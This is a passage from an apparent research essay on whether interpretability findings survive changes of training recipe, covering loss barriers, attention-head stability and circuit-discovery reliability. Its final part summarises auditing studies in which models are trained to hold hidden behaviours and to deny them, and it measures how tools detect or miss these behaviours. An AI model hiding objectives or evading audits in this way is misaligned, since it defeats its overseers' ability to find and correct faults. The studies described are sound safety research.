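Juneja and colleagues used the convexity gaps on held-out MNLI examples to sort the networks into two clusters, of 88 and 12. The gaps were mostly small within a cluster and larger between clusters. Such a cluster is called a basin, because its networks seem to share one low region of the loss. On the part of HANS that detects networks which only compare words, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. Networks from the smaller cluster tended to do better on another part, which detects networks that compare whole phrases. They conclude that the larger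 cluster uses sentence structure, sometimes as a shortcut, while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

This is the best evidence that a barrier can mark a difference in strategy, because the researchers found the clusters without using HANS. But the clusters also differed slightly on ordinary examples, with average accuracies of 84.4% and 83.9%. On a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, scores on ordinary questions separated the two clusters more cleanly than scores on the special test, which used questions with scrambled words. The average F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) were 0.879 and 0.872 on ordinary questions, a gap of seven standard deviations, and 0.436 and 0.424 on scrambled ones, a gap of 2.4. The ordinary scores of a hundred runs could therefore have revealed the two groups, which counts against premise 3 here. An engineer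 with only a few runs, though, would probably have attributed the difference to chance.

Longer training did not bring the clusters together. On the duplicate questions, networks near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those well inside either cluster moved further in. The distinct clusters did disappear when Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new final layer by itself before training the whole network. The barriers also shrank, though the HANS scores shifted only slightly.

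Nobody uses that procedure for speed, and the main experiments varied only the seed. They are relevant to premise 2 mostly because they show how much the seed alone can matter. With clusters of 88 and 12, two runs of the same recipe end up in different clusters about 21% of the time.

### Solutions that AdamW and Muon allow

Zhang and colleagues varied the optimizer. Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and starts from the limits that weight decay places on the final weights. With AdamW, weight decay limits the size of each weight, and with Muon, it limits the operator norm. For each optimizer, they consider all weight settings within the limit that fit the training data perfectly. They ask whether this set is connected, meaning that any two solutions in it can be joined by a path that never raises the loss or breaks the limit.

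They prove that it is, for both optimizers, if the network is wide enough. In a very wide network, many neurons switch on for exactly the same training examples, and one can gradually merge these neurons without changing any output on the training data. After enough merging, at least half the neurons are idle, so one can build the second solution in them while shrinking the first.

The theorem can require a very wide network. For Muon, it requires 4P neurons, where P is the number of different sets of training examples that a single neuron can switch on for. With 100 training examples of three numbers each, in general position, P is about 9,900, so the theorem requires nearly 40,000 neurons. A narrower network may also be connected, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

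Whether AdamW's set and Muon's set overlap depends on the data and the strength of weight decay. Weak decay makes both limits loose, so the sets overlap. In some problems, strengthening one optimizer's decay past a critical value separates them. Even then, a very wide network has a zero-loss path between them, but that path must pass through weights that neither optimizer's limit allows.

Two trained narrow networks may have no zero-loss path between them. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with two neurons and training inputs that come in opposite pairs, x and −x. A ReLU neuron can respond to x or to −x but not to both, and every target is nonzero, so each neuron must respond to one input in each pair. Suppose neuron 1 responds to x and neuron 2 to −x. If their weights change gradually until they have swapped roles, neuron 1 must at some point respond to neither input. Neuron 2 can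 respond to only one of them, so the network incorrectly outputs 0 for the other.

Each way of dividing the pairs therefore forms its own island of solutions, ignoring swaps of the two neurons. The researchers choose the data so that AdamW's and Muon's measures of weight size are smallest on different islands. With strong enough decay, each optimizer's limit excludes every island but its own. Any path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution must then reach a loss of at least ½. The loss is half the squared error, so missing a single target of size 1 is enough to produce a loss of ½.

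This proves that two optimizers can be confined to different circuits that fit the same training data perfectly, with different neurons responding to different inputs. But it is an existence proof, with two neurons and specially chosen data and decay. Practical networks are far wider, and extra neurons remove the barrier.

### Paths between GPT-2 models

Zhang and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models, with about 30 million and 50 million parameters, on about 983 million tokens per run. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer. Before mixing two models, they aligned the attention heads, the neurons and the directions the layers use to pass information to one another.

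Straight paths had sizeable barriers even between two models trained with the same optimizer. Across five collections of text, the barriers averaged 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. Replacing the straight path with two segments that meet at a trained midpoint reduced the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

The researchers joined an AdamW model to a Muon model by the same kind of path and measured the loss and one weight matrix's stable rank along it. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 4, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.3.

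| Position on the path | Loss | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW model | 3.51 | 60.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.53 | 61.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.55 | 77.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.53 | 100.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.55 | 108.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.52 | 123.3 |
| Muon model | 3.48 | 139.9 |

The stable rank more than doubled while the loss hardly moved. On paths between two models with the same optimizer, it stayed roughly constant.

The losses in the table give a barrier of about 0.06, close to the barriers between models trained with the same optimizer but different seeds. By this measure, changing the optimizer separated the models no more than changing the seed did. This is only weak evidence against premise 2, because bent paths are easy to find even between networks that use different cues. Comparing straight-line barriers between optimizers and between seeds would be more informative. A barrier of 0.06 is small by the standards of this research,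 but in the NanoGPT speedrun, whether a recipe passes depends on loss differences of a few thousandths.

The shift in stable rank confirms that the two optimizers leave different marks on the weights, but not that the models follow different steps.

### Does a barrier mean a different mechanism?

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks with the same mechanism can be joined by a straight path without a loss barrier, after reordering neurons and making other weight changes that preserve each network's function. Their theorem, proved for a simplified network, supports the converse. It shows that if two networks rely on cues of different complexity, no reordering will give a straight zero-loss path between them. The theorem leaves open whether networks with the same mechanism can also have a barrier between them.

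Two networks that compute the same function can have a barrier of high error on the straight path between them if one has not allowed for rescaling. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the correct output equals the input. The weights 4 and ¼ are a perfect solution, and so are ¼ and 4. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are 2.125, and the network multiplies its input by about 4.5. More extreme pairs, such as 100 and 1/100, can make the barrier arbitrarily large. Zhao and colleagues prove that similar barriers exist in much larger networks, and that reordering the neurons in the affected layer doesn't remove them.

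Pairs as lopsided as these are rare in practice. Weight decay tends to balance a network's layers, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the possible solutions. They also cite a 2023 study in which other optimizers found solutions that were less connected than SGD's.

Rescaling is a particular problem when the two networks were trained with different optimizers. Suppose a ReLU neuron has 100 equal incoming weights u and one outgoing weight v, and the task requires uv = 1. The weights have the smallest Euclidean norm when u = 0.32 and v = 3.16, and the smallest max-norm when u = v = 1. If one optimizer produced the first version and another produced the second, the neuron would compute the same function in both networks. But halfway between the two sets of weights, its output would be 37% too large. A researcher might mistake the resulting loss barrier for a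 difference in mechanism.

Modular addition is probably another counterexample. Averaging the weights of two networks that use the same algorithm with different frequencies would probably spoil both sets of circles. Under Lubana and colleagues' definition, the two networks are similar because both answer every question correctly, so the conjecture predicts no barrier between them. A short experiment could check whether there is one.

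Results from language models are another reason for caution. When Juneja and colleagues repeated their MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pre-training, they found barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, so the barriers did not sort the models by strategy as they had with BERT. A barrier is much more convincing evidence of different mechanisms when it separates whole groups of networks and an independent test finds that the groups behave differently.

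### Does a low-loss path mean the same mechanism?

A bent low-loss path between two networks doesn't show that they share a mechanism, because such paths easily join networks that use different cues. Juneja and colleagues also found bent paths between BERT models from the two clusters. The loss on MNLI was nearly constant along these paths, but the loss on HANS rose to a peak partway along.

The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a straight path is better evidence of shared mechanisms, but it isn't proof either. In the earlier model with two weights, x and y, which fits its only training example whenever 2x + y = 2, the solutions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) lie on a straight line of perfect solutions, but only (0.8, 0.4) uses the second input. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception, and their simplified theory suggests that it can arise when two cues are about equally complex. A network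 might therefore switch between two equally simple shortcuts without crossing any barrier.

A change that barely affects a network's loss on familiar data can still affect its performance on other data. Zhang and colleagues tested their path between an AdamW model and a Muon model on a kind of text not used in training. The barrier was small on the familiar text. On the unfamiliar text, models on the path did better than interpolating between the two endpoints' results would predict, so they were not interchangeable with the originals. This may not be due to mixing optimizers, since Juneja and colleagues saw the loss on HANS improve between two BERT models from the same cluster.

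A low-loss path also doesn't mean that training would move along it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that the loss surface curves more steeply around the middle of such paths than around the ends. They compare the path to the floor of a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Random batches constantly knock the weights up the walls. Where the walls are steep, this costs more, and on average the weights drift towards the wider part of the valley, even if the floor is level. In their simplified model, the effect is the same as adding

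T ln g

to the loss, where g is the steepness of the walls and T is the strength of the noise. If the walls become four times as steep, the weights face an extra climb of about 1.4T.

To observe the drift, the researchers placed an image classifier partway along a low-loss path and continued training, moving the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The network returned to the nearer end, even over a stretch where the loss rose slightly. It returned faster with smaller batches and with higher learning rates, and the effect seemed stronger for Adam and for SGD with momentum than for plain SGD.

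Engineers change all these settings to make training faster, and doing so could also alter how firmly a run stays near one solution, even when a low-loss path leads to another. The result from Di Carlo and colleagues describes how training might keep a network from moving from one mechanism to another. It does not show whether the networks they joined had different mechanisms, because they did not examine them.

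## Whether interpretability findings carry over to another recipe

A loss barrier compares two whole networks, but an interpretability finding is usually about one part of one network. Given the opening "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna handed the ball to", for example, language models tend to continue with "Tom". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. A researcher who has worked out how one model does it might want to apply the results to a model trained with a different recipe.

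An interpretability result might be an algorithm, such as detecting the name that occurs twice, shifting attention away from it and copying the other name. It might also be a component, such as the attention head that does the copying, or a setting for an interpretability tool. For example, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, suggest noise of strength 0.2 as a starting point for testing whether a circuit found in the smallest GPT-2 is reliable.

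Claims about a network's algorithm, claims about its individual components, and tool settings can fail separately. On modular addition, Sager and colleagues found the same algorithm in networks trained with different learning rules, although the number of neurons that carried it out varied widely. A claim about a numbered head can fail even on a second seed, because the order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary. A tool setting can fail when only the scale of the activations changes. Méloux and colleagues add noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, so if another recipe made those vectors half as long, noise of 0.2 would be twice as large relative to them.

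### How well attention heads match across seeds

To judge whether an attention head survives a change of recipe, a researcher first needs to know how well it survives a change of seed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), using 26 configurations of small language models. Twenty-four had two, four or eight layers, and the researchers trained each from 50 seeds. The other two were versions of the 12-layer GPT-2, with five seeds each. Half the configurations used Adam and half AdamW.

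For each prompt, an attention head produces a table of weights that shows how much each token attends to each earlier one. Bali and colleagues compared two heads by the cosine similarity of their tables, which is 1 when the patterns are identical, and averaged it over 100 prompts to get s(h, k) for heads h and k. The stability of head h is then

S(h) = average over the other models of [largest s(h, k) among heads k in the same layer].

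If a head's best matches in three other models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is 0.7.

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Dips in the middle layers were larger in deeper models. Letting a head match a head in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, while another attends only to the previous token. They do different jobs, but on a prompt of n tokens their similarity is

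√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n),

which is 0.72 for four tokens and 0.30 for fifty. Short prompts therefore make different heads look alike. This may explain part of another result, that stability fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues also found that the heads within an early or late layer resembled one another more than those within a middle layer. If all eight heads in a layer have similar patterns, almost any of them will find a good match in another model, so some of the stability at the two ends may only be redundancy.

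### The gain from AdamW

Models trained with AdamW had more stable attention heads than those trained with Adam. Stability improved clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, but only slightly in the shallower models with feed-forward layers. AdamW also narrowed the gap between the most and least stable layers. Bali and colleagues show these gains in graphs but don't give numbers. Perplexity on held-out text hardly changed.

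The comparison between AdamW and Adam is a test of weight decay, because the two optimizers are identical without it. The AdamW runs used a decay of 0.1 and the Adam runs used none. For GPT-2, the learning rate was also twice as high with AdamW, so that pair can't isolate the effect of decay.

Bali and colleagues suspect that weight decay helps by limiting weight growth. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine which tokens an attention head attends to, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, and each value was calculated from at most 12 layers.

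The result supports premise 3, because a choice that barely affected the usual score changed how repeatable the model's internals were. It is weaker evidence about premise 2, because Bali and colleagues matched Adam models only with other Adam models, and AdamW models only with other AdamW models. Each recipe could produce the same heads in every run, even if those heads differed between recipes. Greater stability under AdamW therefore doesn't mean that a finding from an Adam model will hold in an AdamW model.

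A stable attention pattern shows only where a head gets its information. In the IOI task, name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads both attend to names, but name-mover heads make the model more likely to output the name they attend to, and copy-suppression heads make it less likely. Matching heads across models by attention alone could pair one type with the other. A poor match doesn't prove that the algorithm has changed, because two heads in the second model might together do what one head does in the first.

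The residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, was more similar across seeds than the attention heads were, and the choice of optimizer made no major difference to it. This is one sign that the heads' differences partly cancel out. But Bali and colleagues used a different similarity index for the stream than for the heads, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

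### The same algorithm with different heads

The best evidence that findings can carry over comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens.

Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" stopped performing that function just as a head six layers later began performing it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

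Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the IOI algorithm had changed too. In the finished model, it had three steps:

1. Induction heads and similar heads detect the repeated name.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from that name.
3. Name movers copy the remaining name, and copy-suppression heads make the repeated one less likely.

At each checkpoint they identified the relevant heads afresh and measured how much each step depended on them:

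share = (effect of disabling the proposed heads) / (effect of disabling every component that could affect that step).

If disabling everything lowered the model's preference for the right name by 2.0, and disabling only the proposed heads lowered it by 1.4, the share would be 70%. The measured shares were above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models. The models differed slightly. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that detects repeated names.

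So a description of the algorithm remained useful after the list of heads had gone out of date. But a share just above 50% means other components could contribute nearly as much, and their contributions could have changed unnoticed.

Tigges and colleagues point out a larger limitation, which is that the Pythia models share an architecture and a training setup. Their result extends a finding to other model sizes and stages of training, but they didn't test other recipes. Comparisons with GPT-2 are less encouraging. Copy-suppression heads lowered performance in the IOI circuit that researchers first found in GPT-2, but they help in Pythia. Sun and Toneva's test for shared interpretations also gave a low score between the two families. But GPT-2 and Pythia differ in data, architecture and recipe, so nobody can say which difference is responsible. Tigges and colleagues also expect that harder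 tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might show less consistency.

### Five ways in which a finding might generalize

Circuits in two models can match in some respects and not in others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes for comparing them:

| Axis | What two models would have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have components that do the same job |
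| Developmental | The components appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region or structure in weight space |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as further evidence. Induction heads do well on four of the five axes. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar times in training and at similar relative depths, and they work with a head that attends to the previous token.

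Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on these previous-token heads in four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each. For each head, Trott measured the average attention from each token to the one before it. In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

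The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed. Trott concludes that training constrains the timing of these heads more tightly than their location.

Changing the recipe might reverse that. Trott's models shared the same data and training setup, whereas a faster optimizer is meant to reach each stage of learning sooner. A claim that a head appears after 2 billion tokens would therefore be among the first to fail under a speed intervention, though the head might still appear at the same loss. Configurational claims may also fail to carry over, since Zhang and colleagues found that AdamW and Muon leave weight matrices with different singular values. Functional and relational claims come closest to describing an algorithm, but Trott's experiment didn't test them because it measured only where the heads attend,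 not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

### Differences that come from the method

When circuits from two models differ, the cause may be the method that found them. A researcher can measure the importance of one connection by replacing its signal with the signal from an altered sentence and seeing how the output changes. Doing this for every connection in a language model takes too long. A popular shortcut called EAP-IG estimates all the effects together by multiplying

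(change in the signal) × (gradient of the output score with respect to the signal),

with the gradient averaged over several points between the altered sentence and the original. Tigges and colleagues used this method too.

Méloux and colleagues tested how repeatable the circuit-finding method is by applying it many times to the same three models, GPT-2 and two versions of Llama with a billion parameters each, on IOI and two other tasks. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often a circuit, run by itself, gave a different answer from the full model.

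| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard index | Average disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| A new set of examples from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

If two circuits have 20 connections each, an index of 0.56 means they share about 14. The model was the same in every run, so all of this variation came from the examples.

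The method's own settings had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tried seven variants of the method on one Llama model, using a task where the model completes a date with a later year. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the model on 19 or 20% of examples. The most typical of the seven circuits was among these six, and its overlap with the other five ranged from 0.09 to 0.57.

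Some of the instability may just come from inaccurate circuits. On IOI, the circuits from the same Llama model didn't match its output on 69 to 82% of examples, so they explained little of its behaviour. Circuits in GPT-2 were more accurate and more stable.

Li and Subramani (2026) found a related problem in newer models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which applied two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to six tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher who used one method on an AdamW model and the other on a Muon model could therefore find a large difference that the optimizer didn't cause.

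Similar circuits can also be misleading. Li and Subramani built circuits from large components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks) and from single neurons. They measured how much of one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's examples. They also compared how much accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with how much it lost when they removed another task's circuit.

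| Circuit | Share that recurs (median) | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Large components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Large components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of large components were consistent from one example to the next but hardly specific to their task. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. If models from two recipes shared 80% of their IOI circuit components, the overlap might only reflect feed-forward blocks that every task needs. It would count as evidence only if it were higher than the overlap between unrelated tasks. Neuron circuits avoid this problem, but so few of their neurons recur across examples that they barely describe the task as a whole.

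Consistency also changed during training. In the language model OLMo-2-1B, the recurring share was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Two recipes that train at different speeds could therefore seem to differ in consistency only because one model is further along.

### Several valid circuits in one network

More examples and better settings would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't help if a network contains more than one circuit that passes the tests. Suppose two neurons compute the same answer and either is enough to produce the right output. A circuit with only the first neuron reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one with only the second. The two circuits don't overlap, and no test of whether a circuit is sufficient can distinguish them.

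Méloux and colleagues described this problem as non-identifiability in another 2025 paper. They write that incompatible explanations can all satisfy the field's usual criteria, and that researchers can even find incompatible circuits in networks that behave randomly.

The problem extends to language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for several circuits for one task and penalized overlap between them. The circuits they found shared almost no connections, yet each was small, reproduced the model's behaviour and met their test of completeness. Because the search penalized overlap, the result doesn't show how much the circuits from two ordinary searches would differ.

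*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can solve different examples of a task by different mechanisms, and that researchers merge these into one circuit when they average over all the examples. It proposes grouping the examples first and finding a circuit for each group. In one test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three. If two training recipes produced models that used the same mechanisms in different proportions, the averaged circuits would differ.

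Different circuits may also carry out the same steps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes its title from this possibility and examines the effects of varying the inputs and of evaluating circuits at different levels of detail.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) gives an example of how much the level of detail matters. The researchers used transformers that predict the next step of a mathematical proof. The rules of proof were fixed and only the surface wording varied, so they could trace differences between circuits to their own choices about which kind of circuit to report and how to represent the attention heads. Exact overlap between connections was low, at times no better than chance, but the set of selected heads was much more stable.

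The same paper compares models that began reinforcement learning from different earlier checkpoints. The ranking of these training conditions by circuit size stayed the same whichever way the researchers extracted the circuits. A coarse comparison between recipes can therefore be reliable even when a circuit's list of connections is not.

In *The Parliament in the Model*, Parekh proposes running circuit discovery many times, with different examples, methods and thresholds, and keeping what stays stable. This should remove accidents of a single run. But Li and Subramani's results suggest it could also favour general-purpose components, because those recur most often. A component that appears in every run for IOI may also appear in every run for arithmetic.

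### Comparing circuits across optimizers

The choice of optimizer can change a language model's internals. Researchers at Anthropic had noticed that a few channels of the residual stream carry unusually large values, and suspected that Adam was the cause. Caples and co-workers confirmed this by replacing Adam with SGD, which produced no outlier channels. A tool that looks for unusually large channels would therefore give different results on a model trained with Adam and one trained with SGD. But this doesn't show that the optimizer changes the model's circuits, and SGD's weaker performance on language models could complicate the comparison.

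To test premise 2 directly, researchers would train language models on the same data with different optimizers, match their losses and compare their circuits. A first version would need no new training, because Bali and colleagues published the weights of all their models, including 50 trained with Adam and 50 with AdamW for each of the smaller designs. Someone could match the heads of the Adam models with those of the AdamW models. Suppose the average score were 0.70 among Adam models and 0.80 among AdamW models. A score of about 0.75 between the two groups would suggest that both recipes produce similar heads, with more variation under Adam. A score of 0.55 would suggest that weight decay leads to different heads.

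That would still only compare attention patterns, and it would test weight decay rather than a new optimizer. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with AdamW and Muon but did not trace circuits in them. A researcher could repeat those runs, giving Muon a shorter training schedule so that it ends at AdamW's loss, and then trace the circuits in both models. Stopping the longer Muon run early would be a poorer match because its learning rate would still be high.

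The next step would be to find circuits for IOI and a few other tasks in every model, using the same examples and settings and at least two discovery methods. Heads have no fixed order, so the comparison should be by role, for example using the shares that Tigges and colleagues calculated for each step of the algorithm. The difference between optimizers would have to be larger than the differences between repeated searches in one model, between discovery methods, and between seeds of one recipe. Overlap between unrelated tasks would show how much similarity to expect from shared components alone.

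The number of seeds limits what such an experiment can prove. One way to test a difference is to shuffle the optimizer labels among the models and see how often this produces a gap as large as the real one. With three models per optimizer, there are only ten ways to divide the six into two equal groups, so chance alone would produce even the clearest result one time in ten. With five per optimizer, there are 126 ways, which lowers that probability to below 1%.

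To test the tool settings separately, the researcher could analyse each Muon model twice, first with the settings tuned on AdamW models and then after retuning them. If the IOI algorithm appeared only in the second analysis, the finding about the algorithm would have carried over to Muon, but the tool settings would not.

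## What this means for auditing AI systems

An auditor uses interpretability tools on a model that someone else trained and whose faults are unknown. If a tool works only on models trained like the ones it was developed on, it may detect nothing in a model trained differently. The auditor then can't easily tell whether the model is harmless or the tool has failed.

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviours in an AI system, such as flattering users or tilting policy advice towards one country. Black-box auditors only send the model prompts and read its replies. White-box auditors also read or change its activations, which could help if a model behaves well only while someone is testing it.

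### Planting behaviours to test the tools

Researchers measure how often audits succeed by testing them on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. They can't use ordinary models for this because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier auditing game in which three of four human teams discovered a model organism's hidden objective. People can play such a game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers also use AI agents as investigators.

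Such a test is informative only if the planted behaviour is about as hard to find as one that arose by accident. Most model organisms are made by narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small dataset about the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves a mark that is easy to read.

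They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j they calculated

d_j = average over texts of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original).

Averaging cancels changes that depend on the text. If the differences on three texts are (1, 3), (1, −2) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), which leaves only the shift that fine-tuning made on all three.

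The researchers then translated this shift into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens most closely associated with the shift included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added a multiple of the shift to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent that also had these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

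They suspect that the mark is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a constant shift towards finance lowers the loss on all of them. When they removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as expected if the mark is overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the mark, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well.

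A tool can therefore succeed on these model organisms by detecting the topic of the training data, without detecting the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A fault that developed during broad training might not leave a detectable trace of a topic.

### Documents and demonstrations

Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they planted the behaviours. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour they used two kinds of training data. One was 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which a fictional AI model showed the behaviour. The other was 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it.

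The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave them examples of answers that revealed nothing. A method called KTO also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two kinds of data and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models.

An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after each run. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The table shows how much the investigator's success rate changed on average when it could use one of five white-box tools as well as ordinary chat.

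| Data used to plant the behaviour | After SFT against confession | After KTO against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

The tools helped in only one of the four groups. In that group, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, and the gain was much larger for some behaviours. The investigator identified opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs on the group's model with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations.

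White-box tools can lower the success rate because they distract the investigator. One tool shifted the models' activations towards honesty, which often made the models claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads. The best tools were black-box ones that used a second model to write many varied prompts. The most successful of these had a success rate of 58.0% across all the models, compared with 35.5% for chat alone.

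A researcher who had tested white-box tools only on document-trained models with the weaker confession training would have overestimated how useful the tools are. But these results don't isolate the effect of the training method on the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama, but didn't match the strength of the behaviour across methods. Some models may have been harder to audit because they showed their behaviour less often.

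### Seven ways to train the same behaviour

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, matched the strength. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo2-1B, whose training data and methods are public, and Google's Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, and mentioning submarines in any military discussion.

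They trained each behaviour in seven ways. Six of these started from a finished model and used one of three kinds of training:

- imitating conversations that demonstrate the behaviour;
- reading synthetic documents that convey it indirectly, such as news articles and advertisements;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the preferred one.

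The researchers ran each of these with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, was meant to resemble how a fault might arise during a model's normal development. They repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training, but changed some of the data so that the preferred answers showed the behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues matched the models by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. They then measured how often each model showed its behaviour on 435 relevant prompts. The OLMo models gave false baking facts in 23 to 31% of answers, favoured Italian food in 9 to 15% and mentioned submarines in 75 to 81%. On unrelated prompts, the behaviours appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents from the main results because an AI investigator could often guess the behaviour from those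 models' ordinary writing.

They then applied four white-box tools, in each case using the model from before the behaviour was planted as a reference:

| Tool | How it works | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A language model trained for the purpose answers questions about another model's activations | How often an investigator identifies the behaviour |
| Activation steering | Adds the average difference from the reference model to the activations while the model writes | How close an investigator's guess is, from 1 to 5 |
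| Logit lens | Converts activations in a middle layer directly into probabilities for tokens | Probability given to words related to the behaviour |
| Jacobian lens | Does the same, with a correction for how representations change between layers | The same |

The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders but found little usable signal.

The tools revealed a behaviour much more easily in some models than in others, even when the models showed it equally often. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in those trained with integrated DPO. Models trained with integrated DPO were the hardest or second hardest for activation oracles and steering on every behaviour and both base models. The ranking of the other training methods varied by behaviour, and sometimes by base model.

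These differences were larger than those caused by the order of the training data. For the baking behaviour, the researchers trained each OLMo version with three different orders, and the three scores for each version were usually close. This is good evidence that the method mattered. However, the tools were generally poor at finding this behaviour, and low scores leave little room for variation. Nobody repeated the test on a behaviour that was easier to find.

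In eight comparisons of OLMo models, adding unrelated data substantially lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four, even though Minder and colleagues had found that much smaller amounts reliably weakened the traces. Adding unrelated data is therefore not a dependable way to make a model organism more realistic.

The source of the training data also mattered. Szablewski and colleagues trained a second set of submarine models on synthetic data, using the same methods and matching the strength of the behaviour. These models were generally harder to interpret than the first set, but the size of the difference varied by method.

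### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Developers often use it to get much of a large teacher's ability in a small student that takes less compute to run.

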